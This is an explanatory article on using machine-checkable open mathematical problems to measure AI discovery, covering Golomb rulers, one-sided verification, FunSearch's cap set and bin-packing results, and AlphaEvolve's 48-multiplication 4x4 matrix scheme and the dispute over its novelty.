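# Open problems with machine-checkable answers as tests of AI discovery

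## What a machine-checkable open problem is

A machine-checkable open problem is an unsolved question whose proposed answers a computer program can test. Most such problems come from mathematics and computer science, and the answer to most of them is an object rather than a proof, such as a larger set with some property, a denser packing of circles, an algorithm with fewer steps, or a way to fill in a grid of numbers. In 2023 Google DeepMind used FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites search programs, to find larger sets for one of these problems. Researchers have since used such problems to show that AI systems can discover something new and, more recently, to measure how often they do.

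How much such a discovery means depends on what exactly the computer has checked. A small case makes this easy to see.

### The Golomb ruler

A Golomb ruler has marks at whole-number positions, placed so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. An ordinary ruler with a mark at every centimetre is not a Golomb ruler, because many pairs of its marks are 5 centimetres apart. Golomb rulers are named after the mathematician Solomon Golomb, but W. C. Babcock had already come across them in 1953 while working on radio channels, where this kind of spacing suppresses a form of interference. Astronomers also place radio telescopes at the marks of a Golomb ruler to get as many different spacings as possible from a few dishes. Shorter rulers use less bandwidth and land, so people try to find the shortest ruler with a given number of marks.

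That question is a machine-checkable objective, meaning a goal exact enough that a program, called the verifier, can check whether a proposed answer meets it or measure how well it does. For a Golomb ruler, the verifier reads a list of numbers, confirms that they are whole and all different, and subtracts each one from every larger one. It rejects the list if any difference repeats, and otherwise reports the largest difference as the ruler's length. Every step is needed; without the test for whole numbers, for example, someone could divide all the marks by ten and submit a ruler a tenth as long.

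The list of marks is a construction, an explicit mathematical object offered as an answer. For example, the distances between the marks 0, 1, 4 and 6 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with no repeats, so a four-mark ruler of length 6 exists. No shorter one can exist, because four marks form six pairs, and six different whole-number distances cannot all be smaller than 6. In general, *n* marks form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the ruler must be at least that long. Such a proven limit on an unknown quantity is called a bound. The four-mark problem is solved because the construction's length equals the bound.

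Counting shows that a ruler with five marks must have a length of at least 10, but the best one, with marks at 0, 1, 4, 9 and 11, has length 11. *Project OGR*, a page by the volunteer computing network distributed.net, lists its ten distances as 1, 4, 9, 11, 3, 8, 10, 5, 7 and 2. They all differ, and although 6 is missing, the rules allow that. Ten subtractions therefore confirm that a ruler of length 11 exists, but they don't settle whether one of length 10 exists.

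The web page *Circular and Modular Golomb Rulers* proves by cases that no five-mark Golomb ruler has length 10. Such a ruler would have marks at 0 and 10 and contain every distance from 1 to 10 exactly once. To get the distance 9 it needs a mark at 1 or 9, and since these are mirror images of each other we can take 1. To get the distance 8 it needs a mark at 2, 8 or 9, but 2 and 9 would each repeat the distance 1, which leaves 8. The marks are now 0, 1, 8 and 10, and the fifth has to supply the distance 6, so it must be at 2, 4, 6 or 7. At 2 or 7 it repeats the distance 1, at 6 it repeats the distance 2, and at 4 it is equally far from 0 and 8. A computer could reach the same result more crudely by trying all 84 ways to place three marks between 0 and 10 and finding that each one fails.

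### Why a check works in one direction

Dimitromanolakis (2002), in *Analysis of the Golomb Ruler and the Sidon Set Problems*, splits the search for an optimal ruler into these same two parts, exhibiting a ruler and then proving that no shorter one exists. A verifier that reads lists of marks can check only the first. If it accepts a ruler of length 11, the optimum is at most 11, but showing that the optimum is exactly 11 this way would require checking every shorter candidate too. Such a check is called one-sided. A construction proves an upper bound when the goal is the smallest possible value, as here, and a lower bound when the goal is the largest possible set.

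If a system looks for a ruler of length 10 and never finds one, the verifier has nothing to check, and the failure could equally mean that the search was poor or that no such ruler exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of open problems that this research organisation maintains, gives a rough guess that between 10% and 40% of them have no solution that a verifier could accept.

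The two parts also differ greatly in how much computation they take. *A Computational Comparison of Optimization Methods for the Golomb Ruler Problem* (2019) reports that one search program took 2.8 hours to find an optimal 13-mark ruler and another 11.8 hours to prove it optimal, while a leaner program took 0.6 and 1.3 hours. Checking the finished ruler takes 78 subtractions. For 24 marks, J. P. Robinson and A. J. Bernstein found a ruler of length 425 in 1967. According to MathWorld's *Golomb Ruler*, distributed.net proved it optimal in 2004, after a four-year computation that went through more than 555 quadrillion rulers. The same proof for 28 marks took about eight and a half years. Nobody knows the optimum for more than 28 marks.

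From 1967 to 2004, the 24-mark ruler was a best-known record, meaning the best published value for a problem that might still have a better one. (When people rather than programs set the record that an AI system has to beat, researchers often call it the human baseline.) In 2004, mathematicians could finally call the same ruler optimal. Some records are much harder to beat than others, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. Rokicki and Dogon, who have computed rulers with up to 40,000 marks, point out that above 16 marks all the best-known rulers come from two algebraic constructions, and that decades of heavy computing have produced nothing shorter. They guess that these constructions always yield the optimum. If they are right, no AI system can beat the 29-mark record.

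For larger rulers, the optimal length lies between a lower bound set by proof and an upper bound set by construction. According to MathWorld, Carter, O'Bryant and Tao proved in 2026 that a ruler with *k* marks is at least *k*² − 1.89*k*^(3/2) long, which is 8,110 for 100 marks. Dimitromanolakis used algebraic constructions to show that for every number of marks below 65,000 there is a ruler shorter than the square of that number, so the optimum for 100 marks is below 10,000. A clever search program could lower the upper bound, but it couldn't raise the lower bound, because that requires proving a better theorem.

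Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, use the term "generator–verifier gap" for cases where answers are hard to produce but easy to check, and they built a benchmark called HorizonMath around it. For Golomb rulers, the gap grows with the number of marks. Adding a 25th mark adds 24 subtractions to the check, whereas Dimitromanolakis estimates that each extra mark multiplies the time needed to determine the optimum by more than ten. At five marks there is hardly any gap, because only 120 candidates of length 11 exist and a laptop can try them all in an instant. An AI system that found 0, 1, 4, 9, 11 would therefore have shown very little. A problem is a useful test of discovery only if trying every candidate is infeasible.

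### Four kinds of task

Problems with machine-checkable answers come in several forms, and acceptance by the verifier is worth something different in each.

The most common task is to beat a record. One example in HorizonMath, closely related to the Golomb ruler, is to find seven rulers with six marks each, such that no distance between marks occurs twice, whether on the same ruler or on different ones, and to make the longest ruler as short as possible. The published record is 112, so an answer must reach 111 or less. (Each ruler has 15 distances, and all 105 must be different whole numbers, so the longest ruler must be at least 105.) An answer that passes the verifier proves that the old record was not optimal, and anyone can repeat the check. It does not establish whether the new record is optimal or whether anyone had put much effort into the old one.

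Other tasks require an object that may not exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10-by-10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and every column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols exactly once. Nobody knows whether three Latin squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to one another, and Wang and colleagues ask AI systems to find them. The task has no record to beat and gives no partial credit. A valid triple would settle the question, but this verifier cannot establish that no triple exists.

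A closed-form task asks for an exact formula for a number that people can so far only compute to many digits. For example, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is 1.644934…, and Euler found that its exact value is π²/6. A verifier can evaluate a proposed formula and compare its digits with the known ones. HorizonMath normally requires 20 matching decimal digits. It also has to forbid answers that copy out the digits or repeat the original computation in disguise, because these would match too. Acceptance proves less here than in the other cases, because a wrong formula can match some of the digits, as 355/113 matches π to six decimal places. A 20-digit match is far less likely to be a coincidence, but it is not a proof, so Wang and colleagues treat an accepted formula as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it.

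Some requests for constructions share this weakness. A mathematician may want a method that works for every whole number, and no program can test them all. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the announcement of its open-problem collection, suggests asking for an algorithm and running it on selected numbers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them very probably contains a general solution, though the verifier checks only those cases.

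Finally, the answer can be a formal proof. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, lets a mathematician or an AI system write a proof in enough detail for a program to check each step. If the program accepts the proof, the statement is proved exactly as written in the formal language. The remaining risk is that this statement differs from what the mathematicians meant. Unlike a construction, a formal proof can also show that something does not exist.

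Golomb rulers are another example, though without Lean. Notik (2026), in *Golomb rulers with real marks*, allows marks at fractional positions but requires every distance to be at least 1 and any two distances to differ by at least 1, which prevents shortening a ruler by scaling it down. Every ordinary Golomb ruler satisfies these conditions, so a lower bound for the wider class also holds for ordinary rulers. Her program divides all possible rulers into cases and gives each case a list of inequalities that, added together with suitable weights, yield the required minimum length. A separate program checks the sums in exact arithmetic. The proof for five marks has 6 cases and takes up 2.5 kilobytes, while the proof for ten has 9,213 cases and takes up 3.1 megabytes. The checker verifies the ten-mark proof, along with the proofs for five to nine marks on which it depends, in about three seconds.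 A claim that no shorter ruler exists can therefore be machine-checkable too, provided that somebody supplies a proof and not just a ruler. For 28 marks, that claim still rests on the exhaustive search.

### Why such problems serve as tests

Examiners usually test AI systems on questions whose answers they already have. Those answers tend to end up on the internet and then in the text on which developers train their models. Researchers call this contamination, and it means that a correct response may show memory rather than skill. An unsolved problem offers some protection, because nobody can memorize a solution that nobody has written down. But a solution unknown to the people who compiled the test may still sit, nearly complete, in a paper they never read, a caveat Epoch AI published before any of its problems had been solved. Wang and colleagues' argument that any correct solution would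 signal genuine reasoning and autonomous discovery is therefore too strong. Once a solution is public, later systems can look it up, so Epoch AI removes solved problems from its collection.

Grading also takes little effort. New mathematics is normally written in prose, which experts must read line by line, and they make mistakes. A verifier takes effort to write, but it can then check thousands of attempts without a mathematician's help. This also makes systems like FunSearch possible, since they need a score for every program they try.

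A test with an answer key cannot measure anything better than the key, and it cannot distinguish between systems that get every answer right. A problem scored against the best known result can leave room for improvement, although how much is usually unknown, and the best known 28-mark Golomb ruler cannot be shortened. A new record can also be useful outside AI, since a shorter ruler or a more efficient algorithm helps anyone who needs one, whereas a perfect score on an old exam interests only people who follow AI.

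A passed check still needs interpretation. Judging the result requires knowing what the verifier measured, against whom the system was competing, and what its makers claimed. Suppose that a system prints a 24-mark Golomb ruler of length 425. The verifier has measured that its 276 distances all differ and that the longest is 425. The competition is Robinson and Bernstein, who had a ruler of that length in 1967 and whose marks are on the web, where any model could learn them. If the makers claim that their system produced a valid ruler, the check is enough to confirm it. If they claim that the ruler is the shortest possible, they are right, but that is known only from a four-year computation by other people. If they claim that it is a discovery, the check can't support them, because it doesn't test whether the ruler was already known.

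## FunSearch and the cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around at the edges. The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points such a collection can have in each dimension. Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in December 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that it had found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, where the best-known record had been 496. They described their results as the first discoveries made for established open problems using a large language model.

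### Three points on a line

Three different points lie on a line exactly when, in every coordinate, their values add up to a multiple of 3. Since each value is 0, 1 or 2, this means the three values in each coordinate are all the same or all different. The card game Set uses the same rule. Its 81 cards have four features with three values each, and players look for three cards that, in each feature, all agree or all differ. The largest collection of cards without such a triple has 20 cards, so the largest cap set in dimension 4 has 20 points.

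The two-dimensional space has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The four triples of these points add up to (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1). None of these sums is a multiple of 3 in both coordinates, so no three of the points lie on a line.

A cap set cannot contain five of the nine points. The nine points form three rows, and each row is a line, so it can hold at most two points of a cap set. Five points would therefore have to split 2, 2 and 1 across the rows. Four lines pass through the point that is alone in its row. One of them is the row itself, so the other four points must lie on the remaining three lines. At least two of them therefore share a line with the lone point, and a cap set cannot have three points on a line.

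Checking a larger cap set is just as mechanical. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a verifier only has to confirm, for each pair, that the third point is not in the set. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs. Finding such a set is much harder, since dimension 8 has 6,561 points and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at around 3^1600. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 splits into nine parallel copies of dimension 6, so its maximum is at most 9 × 112 = 1,008. Sharper arguments lower that bound, but nobody has proved that 512 is optimal.

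### The search loop

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", uses a language model to change part of a program that builds a cap set, rather than to propose the points directly. People first write the program, which builds the set greedily. It gives every point a number, called its priority, and goes through the points from highest to lowest priority, adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. The result is always a valid cap set, and its size is the score. FunSearch changes only the priority function, the short piece of Python code that computes each point's priority.

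The first priority function returns 0 for every point, so the builder takes the points in dictionary order. In dimension 2 this produces the four-point cap set above. In any dimension, the builder accepts exactly the points that contain no 2. It rejects any other point because changing all its 2s to 0s, or all of them to 1s, gives two points that the builder has already accepted and that lie on a line with it. The starting score in dimension 8 is therefore 2^8 = 256. FunSearch raised it to 512 only by putting the same 6,561 points in a better order.

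It did so by repeating four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two priority functions from its database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt as version 0 and version 1, the better one last, followed by the empty heading of version 2. A language model completes the code.
3. The builder runs with the new function. FunSearch discards the function if it crashes or exceeds the limits on time and memory.
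4. Otherwise FunSearch stores the function with its score, and later prompts can use it.

FunSearch is a form of evolutionary program search. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs, a verifier scores their output, and good programs seed the next round. The language model was Codey, a publicly available code model based on Google's PaLM 2, and the team did not train it further. The published results took on the order of a million samples from it.

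A search that always builds on its best program can get stuck, so FunSearch keeps ten separate populations, called islands. Both parents come from the same island, and the new program stays there. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program of a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with score *s* with probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). The temperature *T* starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island fills up, and returns to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. Even at 0.1, one extra point of score makes a group about 22,000 times as likely to be picked. Each island therefore builds mostly on its best programs, and variety depends on having several islands. Within a group, shorter programs are more likely to be picked.

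Later systems changed parts of this loop. FunSearch evolves a single function, whereas Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve can rewrite arbitrary blocks of code (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, *ImprovEvolve*, 2026).

### What the 512-point program revealed

FunSearch matched the existing records in dimensions 3 to 7. In dimension 8, only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points.

The team then read the successful priority function. It compared coordinates in mirrored positions: the second with the eighth, the third with the seventh, and the fourth with the sixth. The researchers called each match a reflection. They also found a pattern in the order in which the builder had added the points. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five. The first group was all the zero-free points with at least two reflections. There are 128 of these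 because 256 points have no zeros, each mirrored pair matches in half of them, and at least two of the three pairs match in exactly half.

The other groups needed further conditions, which the researchers worked out from the points themselves. This gave them an explicit recipe for the cap set that doesn't need the priority function or the greedy builder. It closely resembles the recipe for the optimal 112-point cap set in dimension 6, which Raymond Hill described in 1973. An unordered list of 512 points would have passed the same check, but the researchers would have found it much harder to see this structure.

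Some evolved programs are not instructive. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve to fill grids with as many ones as possible, such that no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. They determined three previously unknown maxima, because their grids reached upper bounds that other people had already proved. Each grid size cost $15 to $30. Of the seven programs they describe in detail, two do little more than print a finished grid. Even readable programs can be narrow. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which applies FunSearch to a problem about permutations, reports that programs evolved for particular cases tend not to work well on others.

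### A bound for all dimensions

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with dimension than about its size in any single dimension. If the largest cap set in dimension *n* has *c* points, its growth rate per dimension is the *n*th root of *c*. The capacity is the least upper bound of these rates over all dimensions. Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity, because pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another produces a cap set in a higher dimension, and this step can be repeated indefinitely.

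The 512-point cap set does not improve the capacity bound, because the eighth root of 512 is about 2.181 and Hill's cap set from 1973 already gives 2.195. To improve the bound, the team ran FunSearch on admissible sets, which are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. All strings in an admissible set have the same length and the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have their nonzero entries in exactly the same positions. For any three strings, there must also be a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and one other digit.

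Fred Tyrrell had obtained the previous bound, 2.2180, in 2022 with a conventional solver. FunSearch raised it to 2.2184 by finding an admissible set of 792 strings of length 12. The researchers then noticed that the program used only the remainder of each position's number after division by 4, which sorts the 12 positions into four groups of three. They checked that rotating the entries within any of these groups leaves the set unchanged. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, fewer than 1% of admissible sets of this kind and size have that symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one.

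The team rewrote the builder to consider only symmetric sets, which made the search space small enough for FunSearch to handle strings of length 24. The resulting set has 237,984 strings and gives a lower bound of 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but it closed only about 0.4% of the gap to the best upper bound, 2.756.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that FunSearch can handle such large objects because it favours short programs, and symmetric objects take less code to describe. They relate this loosely to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects the comparison in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), pointing out that a very short program could find the largest cap set by trying every candidate, given unlimited time. Brevity alone therefore cannot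 explain why FunSearch works, but short programs may still have helped.

Others have raised the capacity bound since FunSearch. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) lists a bound of 2.2208, by Naslund. A year later, in *X-evolve*, Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) announced 2.2203, found by their own evolutionary system, as a new record, though it beat only FunSearch's bound and not Naslund's. The check on their admissible set could not have shown that a higher bound was already known.

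### Packing items into bins

The team also tried FunSearch on a practical problem, online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin without information about later items, using as few bins as possible. Two common rules are "first fit", which uses the first bin with room, and "best fit", which uses the bin where the item leaves the least space. FunSearch evolved a better rule. On test cases with 100,000 items, whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, the new rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. On the smallest set of standard benchmark problems, the figures were closer, at 5.30% and 5.81%.

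Several of the evolved rules share a readable strategy: they put an item into the tightest bin only if it fills that bin almost completely, and otherwise choose a bin with more room. This avoids small gaps that no later item will fit. The score is an average over test cases, so it does not prove how well the rules work on other inputs. The team also evolved the Weibull rule on items from the same distribution as the test items, whereas first fit and best fit are general-purpose rules. Davis could not determine whether those two rules were the strongest available competitors.

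### How strong was the old record?

The record of 496 came from combining cap sets in lower dimensions. The simplest combination, two copies of the 236-point cap set from dimension 7 placed side by side, gives only 472 points, so reaching 496 took some ingenuity. For this approach, Romera-Paredes and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Yves Edel and Jürgen Bierbrauer and a 2004 paper by Edel. It is less clear how hard anyone had searched dimension 8 by computer. The supplement compares FunSearch with a conventional solver only on admissible sets, where FunSearch handled larger cases. It does not show how many points a conventional search would find in dimension 8.

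Later work suggests that someone could have built the 512-point FunSearch cap set from an older one without a language model. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026) turns a 236-point cap set named after Calderbank and Fishburn into one with 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. The new set has three layers with 512, 80 and 512 points, and both outer layers are the FunSearch cap set up to a linear change of coordinates. The paper still lists 512 as the best known size in dimension 8.

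Other AI systems have matched 512, but this means less than the original result did, because the record is now public. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which presents another implementation of FunSearch, warns that newer models may have seen the record-breaking program during training. Zhai and colleagues' system also reached 512, with far fewer calls to a language model, but they told the model to look at relationships between mirrored coordinates, the pattern people had found in FunSearch's program.

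Press coverage overstated the result. Davis quotes a report in *Technology Review* that Google DeepMind had used a language model "to crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics", and *Scientific American* reported that the model did better than human mathematicians. The cap set problem remains unsolved, and FunSearch improved only lower bounds. The problem is famous largely because Terence Tao once called it perhaps his favourite open question. Davis objects that Tao was mainly asking about upper bounds, where Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had made the breakthrough in 2017. Davis, who says he is not an expert in this area, considers the new results "moderately interesting".

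### What people supplied

People chose the problem and wrote the greedy builder, the scoring code and the first priority function. Ellenberg, a leading expert on cap sets, co-wrote the paper. Davis regards Ellenberg's exchange with FunSearch over the symmetry as the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit for it. The program contained the pattern, but a person had to recognise it, test it and rebuild the search around it.

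The language model had a narrow role. Its prompt left out the builder and the scoring code, but the function's one-line description mentioned a cap set, so Davis's statement that nobody told the model which problem it was working on is slightly too strong. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". The Bruhat paper reports no consistent benefit from more expensive models.

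Even so, FunSearch needed the model. The team replaced it with random edits to the code and tried to find a large symmetric admissible set. The random version did better than they had expected, but after more than 50 million programs it was at least 240 strings short of the full 3,003. With Codey, two of five runs found the complete set within 2.5 million programs. FunSearch also failed in this test when the model had to write code that lists all the candidates in order, instead of a priority function, and when every program came from the initial prompt. The second failure doesn't settle whether evolution generally beats simple sampling.

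The 512-point cap set therefore shows what a language model, a hand-written builder and about a million scored attempts can achieve together on a problem that suits them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say a suitable problem has a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress, and a program with one isolated part to improve. They exclude theorem proving because it offers no such score. Davis also asks which other problems the team tried, since the paper reports only those on which FunSearch did well. FunSearch succeeded in 4 of 140 runs in dimension 8, but nobody outside the team can calculate its success rate across problems.

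## AlphaEvolve and 4×4 matrix multiplication

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Nobody disputes that the new method works, but critics soon pointed to a 1968 method that also needs only 48 and a 1970 method that needs only 46.

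### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The school method computes each entry of a matrix product by combining a row of the first matrix with a column of the second. For 2×2 matrices *A* and *B* with product *C*, the first entry is c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method takes 8 in total. For 4×4 matrices it takes 16 × 4 = 64.

Strassen found that seven products are enough for the 2×2 case. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write them as follows:

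- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The entries of *C* are then c₁₁ = p₅ + p₄ − p₂ + p₆, c₁₂ = p₁ + p₂, c₂₁ = p₃ + p₆ and c₂₂ = p₅ + p₇ + p₁ − p₃. In c₁₂, for example, the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, as in the school method.

This saves one multiplication but takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it isn't worthwhile for single numbers. It is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix splits into four 2×2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas hold for the blocks too. They require seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49. The same step can be repeated for larger matrices. Adding two blocks takes only one addition per entry, so for large matrices the number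 of multiplications matters most.

The number of multiplications needed for two *n*×*n* matrices grows as *n*³ with the school method and as *n*^2.807 with Strassen's. A scheme with 48 multiplications for the 4×4 case lowers the exponent to about 2.792. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, the school method needs 1,074 million multiplications, Strassen's needs 282 million and the 48-multiplication scheme needs 255 million.

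### Multiplication as a sum of simple tables

A tensor here is a three-dimensional table of numbers. The tensor for matrix multiplication has one cell for every choice of an entry of *A*, an entry of *B* and an entry of *C*. The cell contains 1 if the school method adds the product of the first two entries to the third, and 0 otherwise. For 2×2 matrices, the table has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, 8 of which contain a 1. For 4×4 matrices, it has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, 64 of which contain a 1.

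Each multiplication in a scheme contributes its own simple table. Strassen's p₁ multiplies a₁₁ by b₁₂ − b₂₂, and the scheme adds the result to c₁₂ and c₂₂. The table for p₁ therefore has 1 in the cells (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₁₂) and (a₁₁, b₁₂, c₂₂), and −1 in (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₁₂) and (a₁₁, b₂₂, c₂₂). Only the first of these cells should end up with a 1, and the contributions of p₇, p₂ and p₅ cancel the other three.

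A table like this is a rank-one tensor, meaning that every cell is the product of three coefficients, one each for the entries of *A*, *B* and *C*. A multiplication scheme is a list of rank-one tensors that add up to the full table. Each term requires one multiplication. Scaling by fixed coefficients isn't counted, because it takes little computation when the entries are large blocks. A scheme with fewer multiplications is therefore a sum with fewer terms, and the smallest possible number of terms is the tensor's rank. Mathematicians have proved that the rank is 7 for 2×2 matrices. For 3×3 matrices, the best scheme known has 23 terms, and nobody knows whether that is optimal.

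Every cell must come out right, which gives one equation per cell. *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) gives the count for 3×3 matrices and 23 terms as 729 of these equations, called Brent equations, with 621 unknown coefficients. The same count for 4×4 matrices and 48 terms is 4,096 equations with 2,304 unknowns. Solving them is hard, but checking a proposed solution takes only multiplication and addition.

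### How AlphaEvolve searched

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is another form of evolutionary program search. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file with hundreds of lines. Users mark the blocks of code that it may change. Each prompt contains earlier programs with their scores and can also include instructions, equations or research papers. The language model usually replies with edits that specify a passage of code and its replacement, so it doesn't need to rewrite the whole file.

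Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro rewrite the programs. Flash is faster and supplies more candidates, while Pro is more capable and occasionally supplies better ones. FunSearch needed a verifier that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. To avoid wasting that time, users can set up an evaluation cascade, running harder tests on a program only if it has done well on easier ones. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, whereas FunSearch used millions. Ernest Davis, who had also reviewed FunSearch, calls this a remarkable improvement and would like to know what caused it (*Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

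The team used AlphaEvolve to evolve a program that searches for schemes, rather than the scheme itself. The starting program was a standard numerical optimizer. It began with random complex coefficients, measured how far the sum of the terms was from the correct table, and adjusted the coefficients step by step to reduce the error. The team ran each new version from several random starting points on a selection of matrix sizes. A version's score depended on the smallest number of terms it reached for each size and on the share of runs that reached it. A version could therefore score higher by reaching the same number of terms more often, even if it hadn't found a shorter scheme.

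Fifteen successive edits changed much of the optimizer. The new version added random noise to the coefficients, sometimes replaced a few of them, and penalized values that were very large or far from an integer or half-integer. These techniques needed no mathematical justification because only the final coefficients had to pass the check.

AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×6 matrix from 93 to 90. For 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, it only matched the records of 23 and 93. The researchers got better results on some sizes by putting their own ideas into the starting program, but the 4×4 result came from a simple starting program. They also used AlphaEvolve on other mathematical problems, including packings and kissing numbers. Davis asks how much human time and computing the results took, and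 how many attempts with different settings, counting the failures as well as the successes.

### Exact and numerical checks

A numerical optimizer works with rounded decimals, so it can make the error tiny without showing that it is zero. A verifier could accept any error below a set tolerance, but a small error does not guarantee that an exact solution exists nearby.

A small example from algebra shows why. Writing *x*²*y* as a weighted sum of cubes of expressions such as 2*x* + 3*y* takes at least three cubes. But for any small nonzero number *e*, the two-cube formula ((*x* + *ey*)³ − *x*³)/(3*e*) equals *x*²*y* + *exy*² + *e*²*y*³/3. With *e* = 0.001, every coefficient is within 0.001 of its target, so a verifier with that tolerance would wrongly accept two cubes as enough. Sums of rank-one tensors can likewise approximate a target with fewer terms than an exact answer needs.

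Novikov and colleagues avoid this by rounding every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer before evaluating the scheme. They also prompted the language models to write programs that produce coefficients close to these values. The coefficients of the 4×4 scheme are complex numbers, so they can include *i*, the square root of −1.

The check then adds up the 48 terms in each of the 4,096 cells. The sum must be 1 in 64 cells and 0 in the other 4,032. Each term is a product of three coefficients whose real and imaginary parts are multiples of 1/2, so the real and imaginary parts of every sum are multiples of 1/8. Any wrong sum is therefore off by at least 1/8, and the check needs no tolerance. If all the sums are correct, the scheme works for every pair of complex 4×4 matrices.

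### Was it the first improvement in 56 years?

Novikov and colleagues write that designing an algorithm "with rank less than 49 over any field with characteristic 0" had been an open problem for 56 years. A field has characteristic 0 if adding 1 to itself repeatedly never gives 0, as in the rational, real and complex numbers. A week after the announcement, *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the algebra program Maple, called this passage mistaken or confusing because it gives the impression that nobody had multiplied 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications.

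A trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 could already multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Multiplying out (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) gives a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + a₁a₂ + b₂b₁. If the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the first two terms are a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, which is half of what an entry of the 4×4 product needs. The other two terms have to be subtracted, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of *A* and b₂b₁ only on a column of *B*, so each can be computed once and reused. This takes 8 products for the rows, 8 for the columns and 2 for each of the 16 entries, which makes 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970 for number systems that allow division by 2, and Rosowski later removed the need for division.

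These methods work only if the entries commute, meaning that *ab* equals *ba*, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices. If the entries are blocks of a larger matrix, Winograd's trick produces b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂, so it cannot be applied recursively. It is also not a sum of rank-one tensors, because it multiplies entries of *A* by each other. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's formulas always keep the factor from *A* on the left and the factor from *B* on the right.

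The 16 May 2025 version of the white paper draws this distinction in a footnote. It acknowledges that algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications exist, but adds that they are not tensor decompositions and cannot be used recursively. Readers online had quoted a broader wording, in which the open problem was to use fewer than 49 multiplications. If that was the original text, the team corrected it by changing "multiplications" to "rank". The abstract that Novikov and colleagues posted in June still claims the first improvement over Strassen in 56 years, but only "in this setting". Google DeepMind (2025) used the same qualification in its announcement.

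Whether a scheme works also depends on the type of arithmetic. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system based on reinforcement learning, found a scheme with 47 terms that can be applied recursively. It works only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A cell that should contain 0 can then add up to 2 and still pass the check, so the scheme fails for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's scheme fails modulo 2 because it uses the coefficient 1/2, and dividing by 2 there would mean dividing by 0.

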